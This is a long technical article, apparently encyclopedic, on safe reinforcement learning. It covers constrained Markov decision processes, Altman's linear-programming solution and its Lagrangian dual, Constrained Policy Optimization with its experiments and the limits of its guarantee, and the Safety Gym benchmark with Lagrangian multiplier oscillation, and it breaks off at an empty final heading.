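# Safe reinforcement learning and constrained Markov decision processes

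## The constrained decision problem and Altman's solution, to 1999

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error which actions earn it the most reward. Safe reinforcement learning also tries to limit the harm the agent does, both during learning and afterwards. Its main formal tool is the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), in which the agent's actions produce both reward and a separate quantity called cost. The agent must collect as much reward as possible while keeping the expected total cost at or below a limit.

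Constrained Markov decision processes came from operations research and control engineering, well before most machine-learning researchers were interested in them. Altman (1999) gave the subject a unified treatment in *Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, which Szepesvári (2020), in *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, still calls the basic reference. For problems with finitely many states, Altman's theory fully characterizes the best policy under the constraint and shows how to compute it, but it assumes the designer knows exactly how the world responds to each action.

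### The problem

A Markov decision process (MDP) describes repeated decisions in a world that changes partly by chance. At each step the world is in some state $s$. The agent picks an action $a$ and receives a reward $r(s,a)$, and the next state is $s'$ with probability $P(s'|s,a)$. "Markov" means that this probability depends only on the present state and action. A distribution $\mu$ gives the chance of starting in each state.

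A policy $\pi$ gives the probability $\pi(a|s)$ that the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$. A deterministic policy always takes the same action in the same state, while a randomised one may choose between actions at random. Policies of this form are stationary, which means that their choices depend only on the current state, not on the history or the time step.

The return is the total reward, with later rewards discounted by a factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. The agent's objective is the expected return,

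$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\, r(s_t,a_t)\Big].$$

With $\gamma=0.9$, a reward of 1 that arrives ten steps from now counts for about 0.35, and a reward of 1 on every step adds up to $1/(1-0.9)=10$.

A CMDP adds a cost $c(s,a)$, a number that the environment gives for each unsafe step. Its expected discounted total $J_C(\pi)$ has the same formula as $J(\pi)$, with $c$ in place of $r$. The designer picks a cost limit $d$, and the problem becomes

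$$\max_\pi J(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_C(\pi)\le d.$$

A policy that meets the limit is feasible. There can be several costs, each with a limit of its own.

A simple example is a vehicle with one state and two actions. "Fast" earns reward 2 at cost 1, and "slow" earns reward 1 at cost 0. The discount factor is 0.9 and the cost limit is 4. Always driving fast gives return 20 and cost 10, which breaks the limit. Always driving slowly gives return 10 and cost 0, which uses none of the allowed cost. The best policy must therefore combine the two actions.

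Communication networks were one reason to constrain costs separately rather than fold them into the reward. Old telephone networks carried calls that all needed the same resources. Later networks carried voice, video and data together, and each type of traffic had its own bounds on delay, data loss and throughput, the rate at which data gets through. In *Applications of Markov Decision Processes in Communication Networks*, Altman describes some networks that offered contracts under which delay and loss would stay within set bounds as long as the user's own traffic did. The operator then had to decide which calls to admit and where to route them. Folding delay and loss into the reward would require an exchange rate between, for example, a lost video frame and a delayed phone call, which the operator is not given. The contract does give limits, and a CMDP takes limits as its input. Stock-keeping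 problems can have the same structure. Kallenberg (2012), in *Derman's book as inspiration*, gives the example of a firm that minimises its total costs while keeping shortages below a set number.

### From policies to a linear program

The standard way to solve an ordinary MDP is dynamic programming, which computes the value of each state from the values of the states that can follow it, then chooses the best action in each. This relies on Bellman's principle of optimality, which says that the rest of an optimal plan is itself optimal from whatever state the agent has reached. The principle can fail when expected cost is limited. Haviv showed in *On constrained Markov decision processes* (1996) that the only optimal policy for a constrained problem may violate it.

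The limit is difficult to handle because it links all the states. How much cost the agent can incur in one state depends on how much it incurs in the others and on where it starts. Szepesvári gives a two-state example in which only the first step counts. Moving from the left state to the right one scores −1 on a safety measure, a step in the right state scores +1, and the expected score must not fall below 0. An agent that always starts on the left must stay there. If it starts there only three times in four, it must stay with probability at least 2/3, because the +1 scores from starting on the right offset some of the −1 scores from moving. A CMDP therefore always includes a fixed starting distribution, whereas an ordinary MDP has one policy that is best from every start.

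Linear programming avoids this difficulty. A linear program maximizes a linear function of several variables subject to linear equations and inequalities, and reliable methods for solving one have existed since the mid-twentieth century. By Kallenberg's account, d'Epenoux applied linear programming to discounted MDPs in 1960, and De Ghellinck and Manne applied it to average-reward problems the same year. In *Some Remarks on Finite Horizon Markovian Decision Models* (1965), Derman and Klein pointed out that linear programming can handle large numbers of side constraints that dynamic programming handles badly. Kallenberg dates the study of constrained MDPs proper from a chapter of Cyrus Derman's 1970 book.

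The key is a change of variables. Instead of searching over policies, one searches over occupation measures. The occupation measure of a policy records how much discounted time the policy spends on each pair of state and action:

$$x(s,a)=\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,\Pr{}_{\pi}(s_t=s,\,a_t=a).$$

(Many authors, including Szepesvári, multiply $x$ by $1-\gamma$ so that its entries sum to 1.) Each visit to a state-action pair at time $t$ contributes $\gamma^t r(s,a)$ to the return, so the expected return is $\sum_{s,a}x(s,a)\,r(s,a)$. Similarly, the expected cost is $\sum_{s,a}x(s,a)\,c(s,a)$. Both are linear in $x$ but generally not in the policy, because changing the action in one state alters how often the agent reaches the others.

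Not every table of non-negative numbers is an occupation measure. The entries have to satisfy a flow equation for each state:

$$\sum_a x(s,a)=\mu(s)+\gamma\sum_{s',a'}P(s|s',a')\,x(s',a').$$

The left side is the discounted time spent in $s$. On the right are the two ways to be there: the agent started in $s$, or it arrived from some other pair one step later, which accounts for the factor $\gamma$. The whole CMDP is then

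$$\begin{aligned}
\max_{x\ge 0}\quad & \sum_{s,a}x(s,a)\,r(s,a)\\
\text{subject to}\quad & \sum_a x(s,a)-\gamma\sum_{s',a'}P(s|s',a')\,x(s',a')=\mu(s)\quad\text{for every } s,\\
& \sum_{s,a}x(s,a)\,c(s,a)\le d.
\end{aligned}$$

Without the last line, this is the linear program for an ordinary MDP. The lecture notes *Linear programming formulation* (2026) cite the ease of adding constraints as an advantage of the method, since each additional cost takes one more line.

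To read a policy back from a solution, divide the time spent on each action by the time spent in the state:

$$\pi(a|s)=\frac{x(s,a)}{\sum_b x(s,b)}.$$

In states that the agent never reaches, the policy can be chosen arbitrarily. Szepesvári proves that memory cannot improve on the best stationary policy in a discounted CMDP. Given the occupation measure of any policy, including one that remembers its whole history, the formula above defines a stationary policy. The occupation measures of both policies satisfy the same flow equations with the same transition probabilities, and since $\gamma<1$ those equations have exactly one solution. The two policies therefore have the same occupation measure, and so the same return and the same cost.

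For the vehicle, $x_F$ and $x_S$ are the discounted time spent driving fast and slow. The flow equation is $x_F+x_S=1+0.9\,(x_F+x_S)$, so the two sum to 10. The program maximises $2x_F+x_S$ subject to $x_F\le 4$. The solution is $x_F=4$ and $x_S=6$, with a return of 14 and a cost of 4. Dividing $x_F$ by the total of 10 gives a policy of driving fast with probability 0.4 at every step.

### The price of cost

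There is a second route to the same answer, and most of the later learning algorithms descend from it. Put a price $\lambda\ge 0$, the Lagrange multiplier, on each unit of cost above the limit, and credit the agent at the same rate for each unit below:

$$L(\pi,\lambda)=J(\pi)-\lambda\,\big(J_C(\pi)-d\big).$$

For a fixed $\lambda$, the term $\lambda d$ is constant, so maximising over policies is an ordinary MDP with reward $r-\lambda c$, and dynamic programming works again. The maximum, $g(\lambda)$, is never lower than the return of a feasible policy, because such a policy has $J_C(\pi)-d\le 0$, which makes the term $-\lambda(J_C(\pi)-d)$ nonnegative. Every $\lambda\ge 0$ therefore gives an upper bound on the return the agent can achieve within the limit. The dual problem is to find the $\lambda$ that gives the lowest bound.

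If the vehicle drives fast with probability $p$, its return is $10+10p$ and its cost is $10p$, so

$$L=10+4\lambda+10p\,(1-\lambda).$$

When the multiplier $\lambda$ is below 1, the best choice is $p=1$, and $g(\lambda)=20-6\lambda$. When it is above 1, the best choice is $p=0$, and $g(\lambda)=10+4\lambda$. The two lines meet at $\lambda=1$, where the bound is 14, the same as the return from the linear program. This multiplier is also the rate at which the best return rises with the limit, so raising the limit from 4 to 5 raises the best return by 1, to 15.

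Altman derives a second linear program from this Lagrangian. Its variables are the price and a value $V(s)$ for each state:

$$\min_{V,\;\lambda\ge 0}\ \sum_s \mu(s)V(s)+\lambda d\quad\text{subject to}\quad V(s)\ge r(s,a)-\lambda c(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'|s,a)V(s')\ \text{ for all } s,a.$$

For the vehicle, the constraints reduce to $V\ge 20-10\lambda$ and $V\ge 10$. The minimum of $V+4\lambda$ is again 14, at $V=10$ and $\lambda=1$.

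With finitely many states and actions, the two programs have the same value whenever a feasible policy exists, by the duality theorem of linear programming. For infinite state spaces, Altman (1998) proved in *Constrained Markov decision processes with total cost criteria* that the two values are also equal under suitable technical conditions.

A slightly stronger requirement, Slater's condition, keeps the price under control: some policy $\pi_0$ must have a cost strictly below the limit. The best return under the limit, $J^*$, then caps the optimal multiplier $\lambda^*$:

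$$\lambda^*\le\frac{J^*-J(\pi_0)}{d-J_C(\pi_0)}.$$

If $\pi_0$ is the policy that always chooses slow, the upper bound on the multiplier is $(14-10)/4=1$, which equals the optimal multiplier in this example. If the limit were 0, no policy would be strictly under it, and every multiplier of 1 or more would solve the dual. Beutler and Ross (1985), in *Optimal Policies for Controlled Markov Chains with a Constraint*, proved a similar result for average-reward problems, showing that if some policy is strictly under the limit, a finite multiplier is enough to bring the cost down to the limit.

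### Why the best policy may toss a coin

Even if the designer knows the right penalty $\lambda^*$ per unit of cost in advance, subtracting $\lambda^*$ times the cost from the reward and solving an ordinary MDP may not solve the constrained problem. Szepesvári calls the contrary argument seriously flawed, and the vehicle example shows why. At a penalty of 1, fast earns $2-1=1$ per step and slow also earns 1, so every policy ties, including always fast, which breaks the limit. At 0.9, fast earns 1.1 and the best policy is always fast, with cost 10. At 1.1, fast earns 0.9 and the best policy is always slow, with return 10. No fixed penalty makes the policy that mixes them 40 to 60 the unique optimum.

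Szepesvári uses this to argue against the "reward hypothesis" of Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, according to which maximising the expected sum of a single reward signal can express all that we mean by goals. A CMDP does not in general reduce to an MDP with the same states and actions. In the vehicle example, however, a single reward fails only if the limit is strictly between 0 and 10. If the limit were 0, any penalty above 1 would give the right policy, and if it were 10 or more, no penalty would be necessary.

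Larger problems work in much the same way. As the Lagrange multiplier on the cost rises, the optimal policy switches from one deterministic policy to another, and Beutler and Ross proved that its average cost never increases. The cost limit usually falls between the average costs of two of these policies. The optimal policy then chooses between them at random at each step, with fixed probabilities.

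When a problem with $n$ cost limits has a solution, some optimal policy randomises in at most $n$ states. This is because the linear program has a solution at a corner of its feasible region, where there are no more positive variables than constraints (leaving aside the requirement that variables be non-negative). With $|S|$ states, there are $|S|+n$ constraints. Every state that the agent reaches uses at least one positive variable, which leaves at most $n$ for additional actions. The same count explains why an ordinary MDP, which has no cost limits, has a deterministic optimum. Szepesvári credits the bound of $n$ states to the third chapter of Altman's book, and Ross had proved the equivalent for average rewards in *Randomized and Past-Dependent Policies for Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* (1989).

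The coin can also come out only once. Piunovskiy and Zhang (2024), in *Extreme occupation measures in Markov decision processes with an absorbing state*, proved for a wide class of problems that $n$ limits call for a mixture of at most $n+1$ deterministic policies, where the agent draws one at the start and keeps to it. For the vehicle that means always fast with probability 0.4 and always slow otherwise. The expected return is still 14 and the expected cost is still 4. But now four runs in ten cost 10 and the other six cost nothing, whereas a coin toss at every step keeps the cost of a typical run within about 1.1 of the average. The CMDP treats the two as equally good, since its limit applies to the average over runs and not to any single run. (A limit of 0 is the exception. Costs here are never negative, so an average of 0 rules out unsafe steps altogether.)

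Random choices are hard to defend in many applications. Szepesvári mentions self-driving cars and websites that randomly choose what each customer sees, which raise questions about who is accountable for the outcome and how anyone could reproduce it. An agent with a clock could avoid randomizing. The vehicle could drive fast for four steps, slowly for two and fast on the seventh, which brings the cost to 3.97, and then use the remaining cost allowance on rare fast steps much later. Without a clock, the only feasible deterministic policy is to always drive slowly, which gives up 4 of the 14 units of return.

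Finding a good deterministic policy is also much harder. Szepesvári recounts a proof by Eugene Feinberg, from 2000, that just deciding whether a feasible one exists is NP-hard, so no known method can do it quickly in every case. The proof turns a road map into a decision problem, with towns as states and roads as actions. Two constraints force the agent to return to its starting town after exactly as many steps as there are towns. A deterministic policy can do that only by visiting every town once, and deciding whether such a tour exists is a classic NP-hard problem. If randomised policies are allowed, the question of feasibility becomes a linear program.

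### A known model, few states, correct costs

All of this assumes that the transition probabilities are known. They are coefficients in the flow equations, so there is no program to solve without them. An engineer who controls a queue can measure arrival rates and service times, but nobody can write down the transition probabilities of a robot in a kitchen. An agent without a model has to learn by acting, and it may incur real cost before it knows which actions are unsafe.

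The state space must also be small, because the linear program has one variable for each pair of state and action. A machine with twelve sensors, each with ten possible readings, has a trillion states, so its program would have at least a trillion variables. Altman's book also covers infinite state spaces and approximates them with finite linear programs, but those programs still enumerate states individually.

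The solution is optimal for the cost function the designer wrote down, and no step of the calculation compares that function with actual harm. Suppose driving fast does 2 units of harm per step, but the designer enters 1. The program has the same solution as before, which is to drive fast with probability 0.4. The stated cost is 4, exactly at the limit, but the real cost is 8.

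## From known models to trial and error: the 2015 survey and Constrained Policy Optimization

Many algorithms for learning without a model have the agent choose actions partly at random, for example by taking a random action in a fixed share of steps. A bad random action does no harm in a simulator, but a real helicopter learning to hover this way may crash repeatedly. Altman's theory did not have to deal with harm during learning, because all computation finishes before the agent acts.

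By the early 2010s, researchers had proposed many methods for making reinforcement learning safer but agreed little on what those methods should prevent. *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning* (García and Fernández, 2015) organised this work and defined safe reinforcement learning as learning policies that maximise expected return in problems where it is important to ensure reasonable performance, respect safety constraints, or both, during learning, deployment, or both. Some of the methods it covers change what the agent maximises, while others keep expected return as the goal and change how the agent explores.

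### Changing the objective

A policy with a high expected return can still sometimes produce a very low return, because expected return is an average. The survey illustrates this with an example from Heger's *Consideration of Risk in Reinforcement Learning* (1994). Policy A has an expected return of $311+2\gamma$ and policy B has $310+2\gamma$, so an agent that maximises expected return chooses A. But A's return can fall to $44+2\gamma$, while B's never falls below its average, which is 266 higher.

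Heger proposed the worst-case criterion, under which the best policy is the one with the highest worst possible return, here B. The corresponding algorithm, $\hat Q$-learning, stores a value for each state-action pair and can only lower it, so a single rare bad outcome permanently reduces an action's value. García and Fernández consider the criterion too restrictive in general. They report that Gaskett tested $\hat Q$-learning in 2003 in a simulated world with a cliff and random slips, and found that its extreme pessimism could do more harm than good.

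Risk-sensitive criteria let the designer choose how cautious the agent should be. A common one approximately maximises $\mathbb{E}[R]+\tfrac{\beta}{2}\mathrm{Var}(R)$, where $R$ is the return of a single run and a negative $\beta$ penalises variability. But variability is a poor measure of danger. The survey reproduces a grid world in which the agent earns 1 for reaching a goal and 0 otherwise, and the run ends if it enters an error state. A policy that heads straight for the error states earns 0 almost every time, so its return has no more variance than that of a policy that heads straight for the goals.

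The grid world comes from *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints*, in which Geibel and Wysotzki define risk as the probability that a policy enters an error state. They look for good policies whose risk is below a threshold set by the user. This problem is a CMDP. If entering an error state costs 1 and ends the run, and costs are not discounted, the expected total cost equals the probability of an error.

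García and Fernández use the term "constrained criterion" more broadly than Altman does. For them it covers a minimum expected return, a maximum variance of the return, and Moldovan and Abbeel's requirement that the agent can, with a set probability, always get back to where it started. New York State's tax department was already using a system built by Abe and colleagues to optimise tax collection under legal, business and resource constraints. A last group of criteria, such as value-at-risk (the level that losses exceed only with a chosen small probability), comes from finance.

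In the survey, García and Fernández raise three objections to constraints. The first is that the designer has to choose the threshold and can easily make it too loose or too strict. This seems less of a problem when the cost counts something concrete, such as collisions, because people can then debate the limit before training starts. The second is that limits on the return or its variance are unsuitable for most risky problems. Achiam (2021), in *Exploration and Safety in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, also rejects such limits, because they mix up how well the agent does its task with how safe it is, and argues for separate cost functions. The second objection therefore does not apply to a CMDP with a separate cost function. The third, that constraints do not prevent fatal consequences in the short term, is harder to answer. A limit on expected total cost allows a fatal action if it is rare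 enough, and an agent that has just started learning cannot yet tell which actions are fatal.

### Changing how the agent explores

An agent that learns only from its own experience must enter a dangerous state before it can label that state dangerous. García and Fernández conclude that in high-risk environments an agent cannot completely avoid undesirable situations without some outside knowledge. The argument is sound. If one of two identical-looking levers is fatal and the agent has pulled neither, it cannot know from experience which one to avoid. The survey describes several ways to supply this knowledge.

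The simplest approach is to give the agent prior knowledge before it starts learning. Martín H. and Lope won the helicopter-hovering task of a 2009 reinforcement learning competition with an evolutionary algorithm. The algorithm's starting population included neural networks that copied error-free teachers, and the algorithm changed them only slightly. However, such prior knowledge stops helping once the agent explores states that the teachers never visited.

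Demonstrations can allow trial and error to take place in a model instead of on the real machine. Abbeel and Ng recorded a teacher's helicopter flights, fitted a dynamics model to the recordings, computed a policy in the model and then tested the policy on the real helicopter. The quality of the demonstrations limits how good such a policy can be.

A teacher can also stay available during learning. In a method that Clouse published in 1997, the agent asks for advice when its value estimates for the available actions are nearly equal. This works badly in mazes, where most actions really do have similar values. García and Fernández had developed a method in which the teacher takes over when the current state is too far from any state the agent knows. They concede that by then it may be too late, and a later version brings the teacher in gradually. In other systems a human watches and decides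 when to step in, but people may intervene in one situation and not in another that is almost the same.

Risk-directed exploration doesn't use a teacher. Gehring and Precup steer the agent towards states where its predictions of future reward are reliable. The agent has to learn these reliability estimates first, so they can't protect it at the beginning, when it has the least information.

### Constrained Policy Optimization

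Three of the four constrained methods in the survey's comparison had run only on problems with small, discrete sets of states and actions. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) extended the constrained approach to robots controlled by neural networks. Its algorithm, CPO, adjusts the network's thousands of parameters $\theta$. In each round the agent acts with its current policy $\pi_k$, records what happens, and uses the record to choose a slightly different policy $\pi_{k+1}$. The difficulty is predicting the cost of $\pi_{k+1}$ before the agent has ever run it.

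The prediction starts from the cost advantage $A_C^{\pi}(s,a)$. This is the extra expected cost of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following $\pi$ afterwards, compared with following $\pi$ from the start. Let $\rho_\pi(s)$ be the share of discounted time that $\pi$ spends in state $s$. An exact formula, which Kakade and Langford proved in 2002, then gives the difference in cost between any two policies:

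$$J_C(\pi')-J_C(\pi)=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\rho_{\pi'},\,a\sim\pi'}\big[A_C^{\pi}(s,a)\big].$$

The formula requires $\rho_{\pi'}$, the states that the new policy will visit, but the agent has data only on $\rho_\pi$, the states that the old policy visited. CPO therefore uses $\rho_\pi$ instead. This gives a surrogate, an estimate of the new policy's cost that the agent can compute from old data. CPO builds a surrogate for the return in the same way.

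Suppose an agent enters a workshop with probability 0.1 and, once inside, has an accident with probability 0.1. If an accident costs 1, the expected cost (ignoring discounting) is 0.01. A new policy doubles both probabilities, which raises the expected cost to 0.04. The surrogate gives only 0.03, because it adds 0.01 for the higher probability of entering and 0.01 for the higher accident probability inside. It leaves out the combined effect of the two changes, since it applies the new accident probability only at the old probability of entering.

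Achiam and colleagues proved a bound on this error. The new policy's state distribution can differ from the old one only as far as its choices of action do, and they showed that the error is at most

$$\frac{2\gamma\,\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}\;\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\rho_\pi}\big[D_{TV}(\pi'\|\pi)[s]\big],\qquad \varepsilon=\max_s\Big|\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi'}\big[A_C^{\pi}(s,a)\big]\Big|.$$

Here $D_{TV}$, the total variation distance, is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two policies' action probabilities in a state. The bound uses the average of this distance over the states that the old policy visits, which the agent can estimate from its data, whereas earlier bounds used the largest distance in any state.

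The bound suggests a very cautious update: add the possible error to the predicted cost, and choose the new policy so that even this total is within the limit. If the first policy is feasible, every later one then is too, provided that the estimates are exact. But when $\gamma$ is close to 1 the error term is so steep that the policy would hardly move. CPO instead drops the error term and limits the size of the step:

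$$\begin{aligned}
\pi_{k+1}=\arg\max_{\pi}\quad & \mathbb{E}_{s\sim\rho_{\pi_k},\,a\sim\pi}\big[A^{\pi_k}(s,a)\big]\\
\text{subject to}\quad & J_C(\pi_k)+\tfrac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\rho_{\pi_k},\,a\sim\pi}\big[A_C^{\pi_k}(s,a)\big]\le d,\\
& \bar D_{KL}(\pi\|\pi_k)\le\delta.
\end{aligned}$$

$A^{\pi_k}$ is the advantage for reward, and $\bar D_{KL}$ is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence, another measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The last line defines the trust region, which CPO takes from trust region policy optimization (TRPO), a 2015 algorithm for reinforcement learning without constraints.

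Even this problem is too expensive to solve exactly for a neural network. For small steps, CPO treats return and cost as linear in the parameters and the divergence as quadratic. Write $g$ and $b$ for the gradients of return and cost, $H$ for the matrix of second derivatives of the divergence, and $c=J_C(\pi_k)-d$ for the amount by which the current policy is over the limit. The problem becomes

$$\max_\theta\; g^\top(\theta-\theta_k)\quad\text{subject to}\quad c+b^\top(\theta-\theta_k)\le 0,\quad \tfrac12(\theta-\theta_k)^\top H(\theta-\theta_k)\le\delta.$$

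Geometrically, the trust region is an ellipsoid around the current parameters, and the cost limit is a flat plane that may slice through it. The solution has the form

$$\theta^*=\theta_k+\frac{1}{\eta}\,H^{-1}(g-\lambda b),$$

where $\lambda$ is the Lagrange multiplier on cost and $\eta$ is a second multiplier, for the trust region. If the whole ellipsoid is on the safe side of the plane, $\lambda$ is zero and the step is an ordinary TRPO step. Otherwise $\lambda$ is just large enough to keep the predicted cost within the limit. With one constraint there is an explicit formula for both multipliers, and CPO computes them afresh at every update, whereas a Lagrangian method carries $\lambda$ over from one update to the next and adjusts it gradually.

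Sometimes the policy is so far over the limit that no step inside the trust region can bring it back within the limit. In the approximate problem, this happens when $c$ exceeds $\sqrt{2\delta\,b^\top H^{-1}b}$, the largest predicted cut in cost that one step can make. CPO then ignores reward and takes a recovery step in the direction that lowers cost fastest. In either case, a line search shortens the proposed step until it meets the constraints as estimated from the recorded data.

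### What the guarantee is worth

Achiam and colleagues describe CPO as guaranteeing constraint satisfaction throughout training, but what they prove for the trust-region update is weaker. If $\pi_{k+1}$ solves the update problem exactly, then

$$J_C(\pi_{k+1})\le d+\frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

With $\delta=0.01$ and $\gamma=0.99$, the guarantee allows the discounted cost to exceed its limit by about $1{,}400\,\varepsilon$. If each step costs at most 1, the total discounted cost of any policy is at most $1/(1-0.99)=100$, so the guarantee excludes no policy unless $\varepsilon$ is below about 0.07. "Constrained Policy Optimization" uses $\gamma=0.995$ and the same $\delta$ in its experiments. The allowed excess is then about $5{,}630\,\varepsilon$ and the maximum cost is 200, so $\varepsilon$ would have to be below about 0.036.

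Shrinking the trust region reduces the excess only slowly, because the excess scales with the square root of $\delta$. To bring the excess down to 1 with $\gamma=0.99$ and $\varepsilon=1$, $\delta$ would have to be about $5\times10^{-9}$, two million times smaller than 0.01. $\varepsilon$ also shrinks if the new policy stays close to the old one in every state. But the trust region limits only the average change, and $\varepsilon$ depends on the worst state, so a large change in a rarely visited state can keep $\varepsilon$ high.

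The proof also assumes exact knowledge of costs and advantages, which the agent can only estimate from samples. Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization*, extend CPO's bound to limits on the probability of a high total cost. They note that their bound, like the original, loosens as the discount factor approaches 1 and does not account for estimation error. *ProSh* (2025), which proposes restricting the agent's actions directly instead, states that trust-region methods give no formal guarantee that an update is safe, even late in training.

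Milosevic, Müller and Scherf (2024), in *Embedding Safety into RL*, report that CPO in practice tends to oscillate around the cost limit and overshoot it. They attribute this to noisy estimates of the cost advantage and to the constraint having no effect on the update until the policy is already close to the limit. Their alternative measures the distance between policies in a way that grows without bound as the cost approaches the limit, so that the ideal trust region contains only feasible policies. The worst-case excess has the same form as CPO's, with a smaller $\delta$. The agent can still cross the limit because it has to estimate the distance.

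### The Circle and Gather experiments

The case for CPO therefore rests mainly on experiments. Achiam and colleagues used two simulated tasks. In Circle, a robot earns reward for running fast around a wide circle but incurs a cost of 1 for each step outside a strip narrower than the circle. There are no walls, so only the cost discourages it from leaving the strip. In Gather, the robot earns a reward of 10 for each apple it collects and incurs a cost of 1 for each bomb it collects. The robots were a point mass, a four-legged "ant" and a simple humanoid, whose policies output 2, 8 and 10 numbers per step, respectively.

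| Environment | Cost limit | Random seeds | Steps of experience per update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point-Circle | 5 | 5 | 50,000 |
| Ant-Circle | 10 | 10 | 100,000 |
| Humanoid-Circle | 10 | 10 | 50,000 |
| Point-Gather | 0.1 | 5 | 50,000 |
| Ant-Gather | 0.2 | 10 | 100,000 |

They compared CPO with unconstrained TRPO and with primal-dual optimisation, a Lagrangian method that they ran with the same trust-region steps. TRPO exceeded the cost limit, which confirmed that the constraint conflicted with the reward. CPO held the cost almost exactly at the limit in both Point environments and close to it in the others. The primal-dual method usually ended up within the limit but often exceeded it during training. In Ant-Circle it stayed roughly within the limit until about update 350, when the ant learned to run and the cost rose faster than the multiplier could adjust. Starting the multiplier at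 1,000 in the Point environments prevented violations but could sharply reduce the return.

In every environment except Point-Gather, Achiam and colleagues had CPO hold an inflated cost at the limit instead of the true one, a technique they call cost shaping. A small neural network predicts the probability that the agent will enter an unsafe state within the next few steps (5 for the point mass, 20 for the other robots), and CPO adds this prediction, scaled down in Ant-Gather, to the cost of each step. The inflated cost is never lower than the true one, so a policy that keeps it within the limit is feasible. When they measured the true cost, they found that shaping made up for almost all of CPO's approximation errors, and that even without it the policies were nearly feasible. However, the predictor learns from the agent's own experience, so it cannot predict a kind of danger that the agent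 has never met. García and Fernández said that only outside knowledge could fill this gap.

The results also depended on tuning. For the ant and the humanoid, one setting in the cost-advantage estimator had to be below 1, or CPO overestimated the cost gradient and took unsafe steps. Achiam and colleagues tried three values to choose this setting. A team training a real robot would have to run this search on the robot or trust a simulator.

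The last experiment in "Constrained Policy Optimization" compared CPO with a fixed penalty in Ant-Circle. With a coefficient of 1 per unit of (inflated) cost, the ant pursued reward and incurred massive costs. With a coefficient of 5, it avoided cost but never learned to earn any reward. Altman's theory would predict something like this, since the best policy under a fixed penalty can jump from one extreme to another as the penalty rises. But the theory is about optimal policies, and an ant that never learns to run may have stopped exploring too early. A coefficient between 1 and 5 might have worked, but the only other value tested was 50.

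Achiam later drew two general objections to fixed penalties from results like these. First, a designer who knows how much harm is acceptable cannot work out the matching penalty coefficient before training. Second, a coefficient that produces a safe final policy does not ensure that the policies used during training are safe.

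## Safety Gym and Lagrangian methods, 2019 to 2026

In 2017 Achiam and colleagues compared CPO with a Lagrangian method in five environments. Other researchers used different tasks and measures of safety, so it was hard to tell which algorithm was better. In 2019 Ray, Achiam and Amodei introduced a common benchmark, Safety Gym, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. In their first results, Lagrangian methods satisfied the constraints more reliably than CPO, which reversed the 2017 finding.

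### The benchmark

Safety Gym simulates three robots. Point moves on a flat plane, Car has two independently driven wheels, and Doggo walks on four legs with three controls each. Each robot has three tasks: reaching a series of goal positions, pressing whichever button lights up, and pushing a box into a goal area. Each pairing of robot and task has one level with some unsafe objects and another with many, for a total of 18 constrained environments. Nine more environments contain nothing unsafe, so researchers can check whether an algorithm can learn the task at all.

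The unsafe objects in Safety Gym include danger zones on the ground, fragile vases, fixed pillars and moving "gremlins". Each step on which the robot does anything unsafe incurs a cost of 1. Episodes last 1,000 steps, and the experiments set an undiscounted cost limit of 25, so a feasible policy averages at most 25 unsafe steps per episode. The layout changes at random before every episode, so the agent cannot memorise one safe route.

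Ray and colleagues measure the average return per episode, the average cost per episode, and the cost rate, which is the total cost over training divided by the number of steps. The cost rate includes harm done during learning, which the final policy's cost leaves out. If the average training episode meets the limit of 25 over 1,000 steps, the cost rate is at most 0.025. Ray and colleagues concede that a run with wild swings in cost can have the same cost rate as a steady one. They rank any agent that ends up over the limit below every agent within it, regardless of return.

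### Adjusting the fine

OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), the announcement of the benchmark, explains Lagrangian methods with a self-driving car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. The designer sets the acceptable collision rate, and training adjusts the fine. After each round, the multiplier changes by

$$\lambda\leftarrow\max\big(0,\ \lambda+\alpha\,(J_C-d)\big),$$

where $\alpha$ is a step size. Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, trace this scheme to a 2005 algorithm by Borkar, an actor-critic method, in which one component chooses actions and another estimates their value. Borkar's proof that $\lambda$ converges to its optimal value requires the policy to learn much faster than $\lambda$ changes.

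The vehicle from the first section, which has a cost limit of 4, is an example of what can happen in the meantime. Suppose that $\alpha=0.1$ and that the agent finds the best policy for the current $\lambda$ in every round.

| Round | λ | Best policy | Cost | Cost minus limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | always fast | 10 | +6 |
| 2 | 0.6 | always fast | 10 | +6 |
| 3 | 1.2 | always slow | 0 | −4 |
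| 4 | 0.8 | always fast | 10 | +6 |
| 5 | 1.4 | always slow | 0 | −4 |

In round 6, $\lambda$ is exactly 1 and all policies tie. Whether the agent then picks fast or slow, $\lambda$ enters a cycle of five rounds, two fast and three slow. Over the cycle, the average cost is 4 and the average return is 14, the same as for the optimal policy. But each round either exceeds the cost limit by 6 or returns 4 less than the optimal policy. A smaller $\alpha$ would keep $\lambda$ closer to 1, but the policy would still jump between fast and slow.

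The update rule for $\lambda$ explains the good average. Each update raises $\lambda$ by at least $\alpha(J_C-d)$, so after $K$ rounds starting from $\lambda=0$, the average cost exceeds the limit by at most $\lambda_K/(\alpha K)$. If $\lambda$ stays bounded, this excess shrinks to zero as $K$ grows. The bound applies only to the average over training, so any one policy, including the last, can be far over the limit.

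A neural network policy changes gradually, so its cost tends to move in waves instead of jumps. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, saw oscillation or overshoot in most Safety Gym environments, with the Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$ lagging the cost by a quarter of a cycle. The lag occurs because $\lambda$ keeps rising as long as the cost is above the limit, so it peaks just as the cost returns to the limit and then pushes the cost far below it.

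### What a zero duality gap promises

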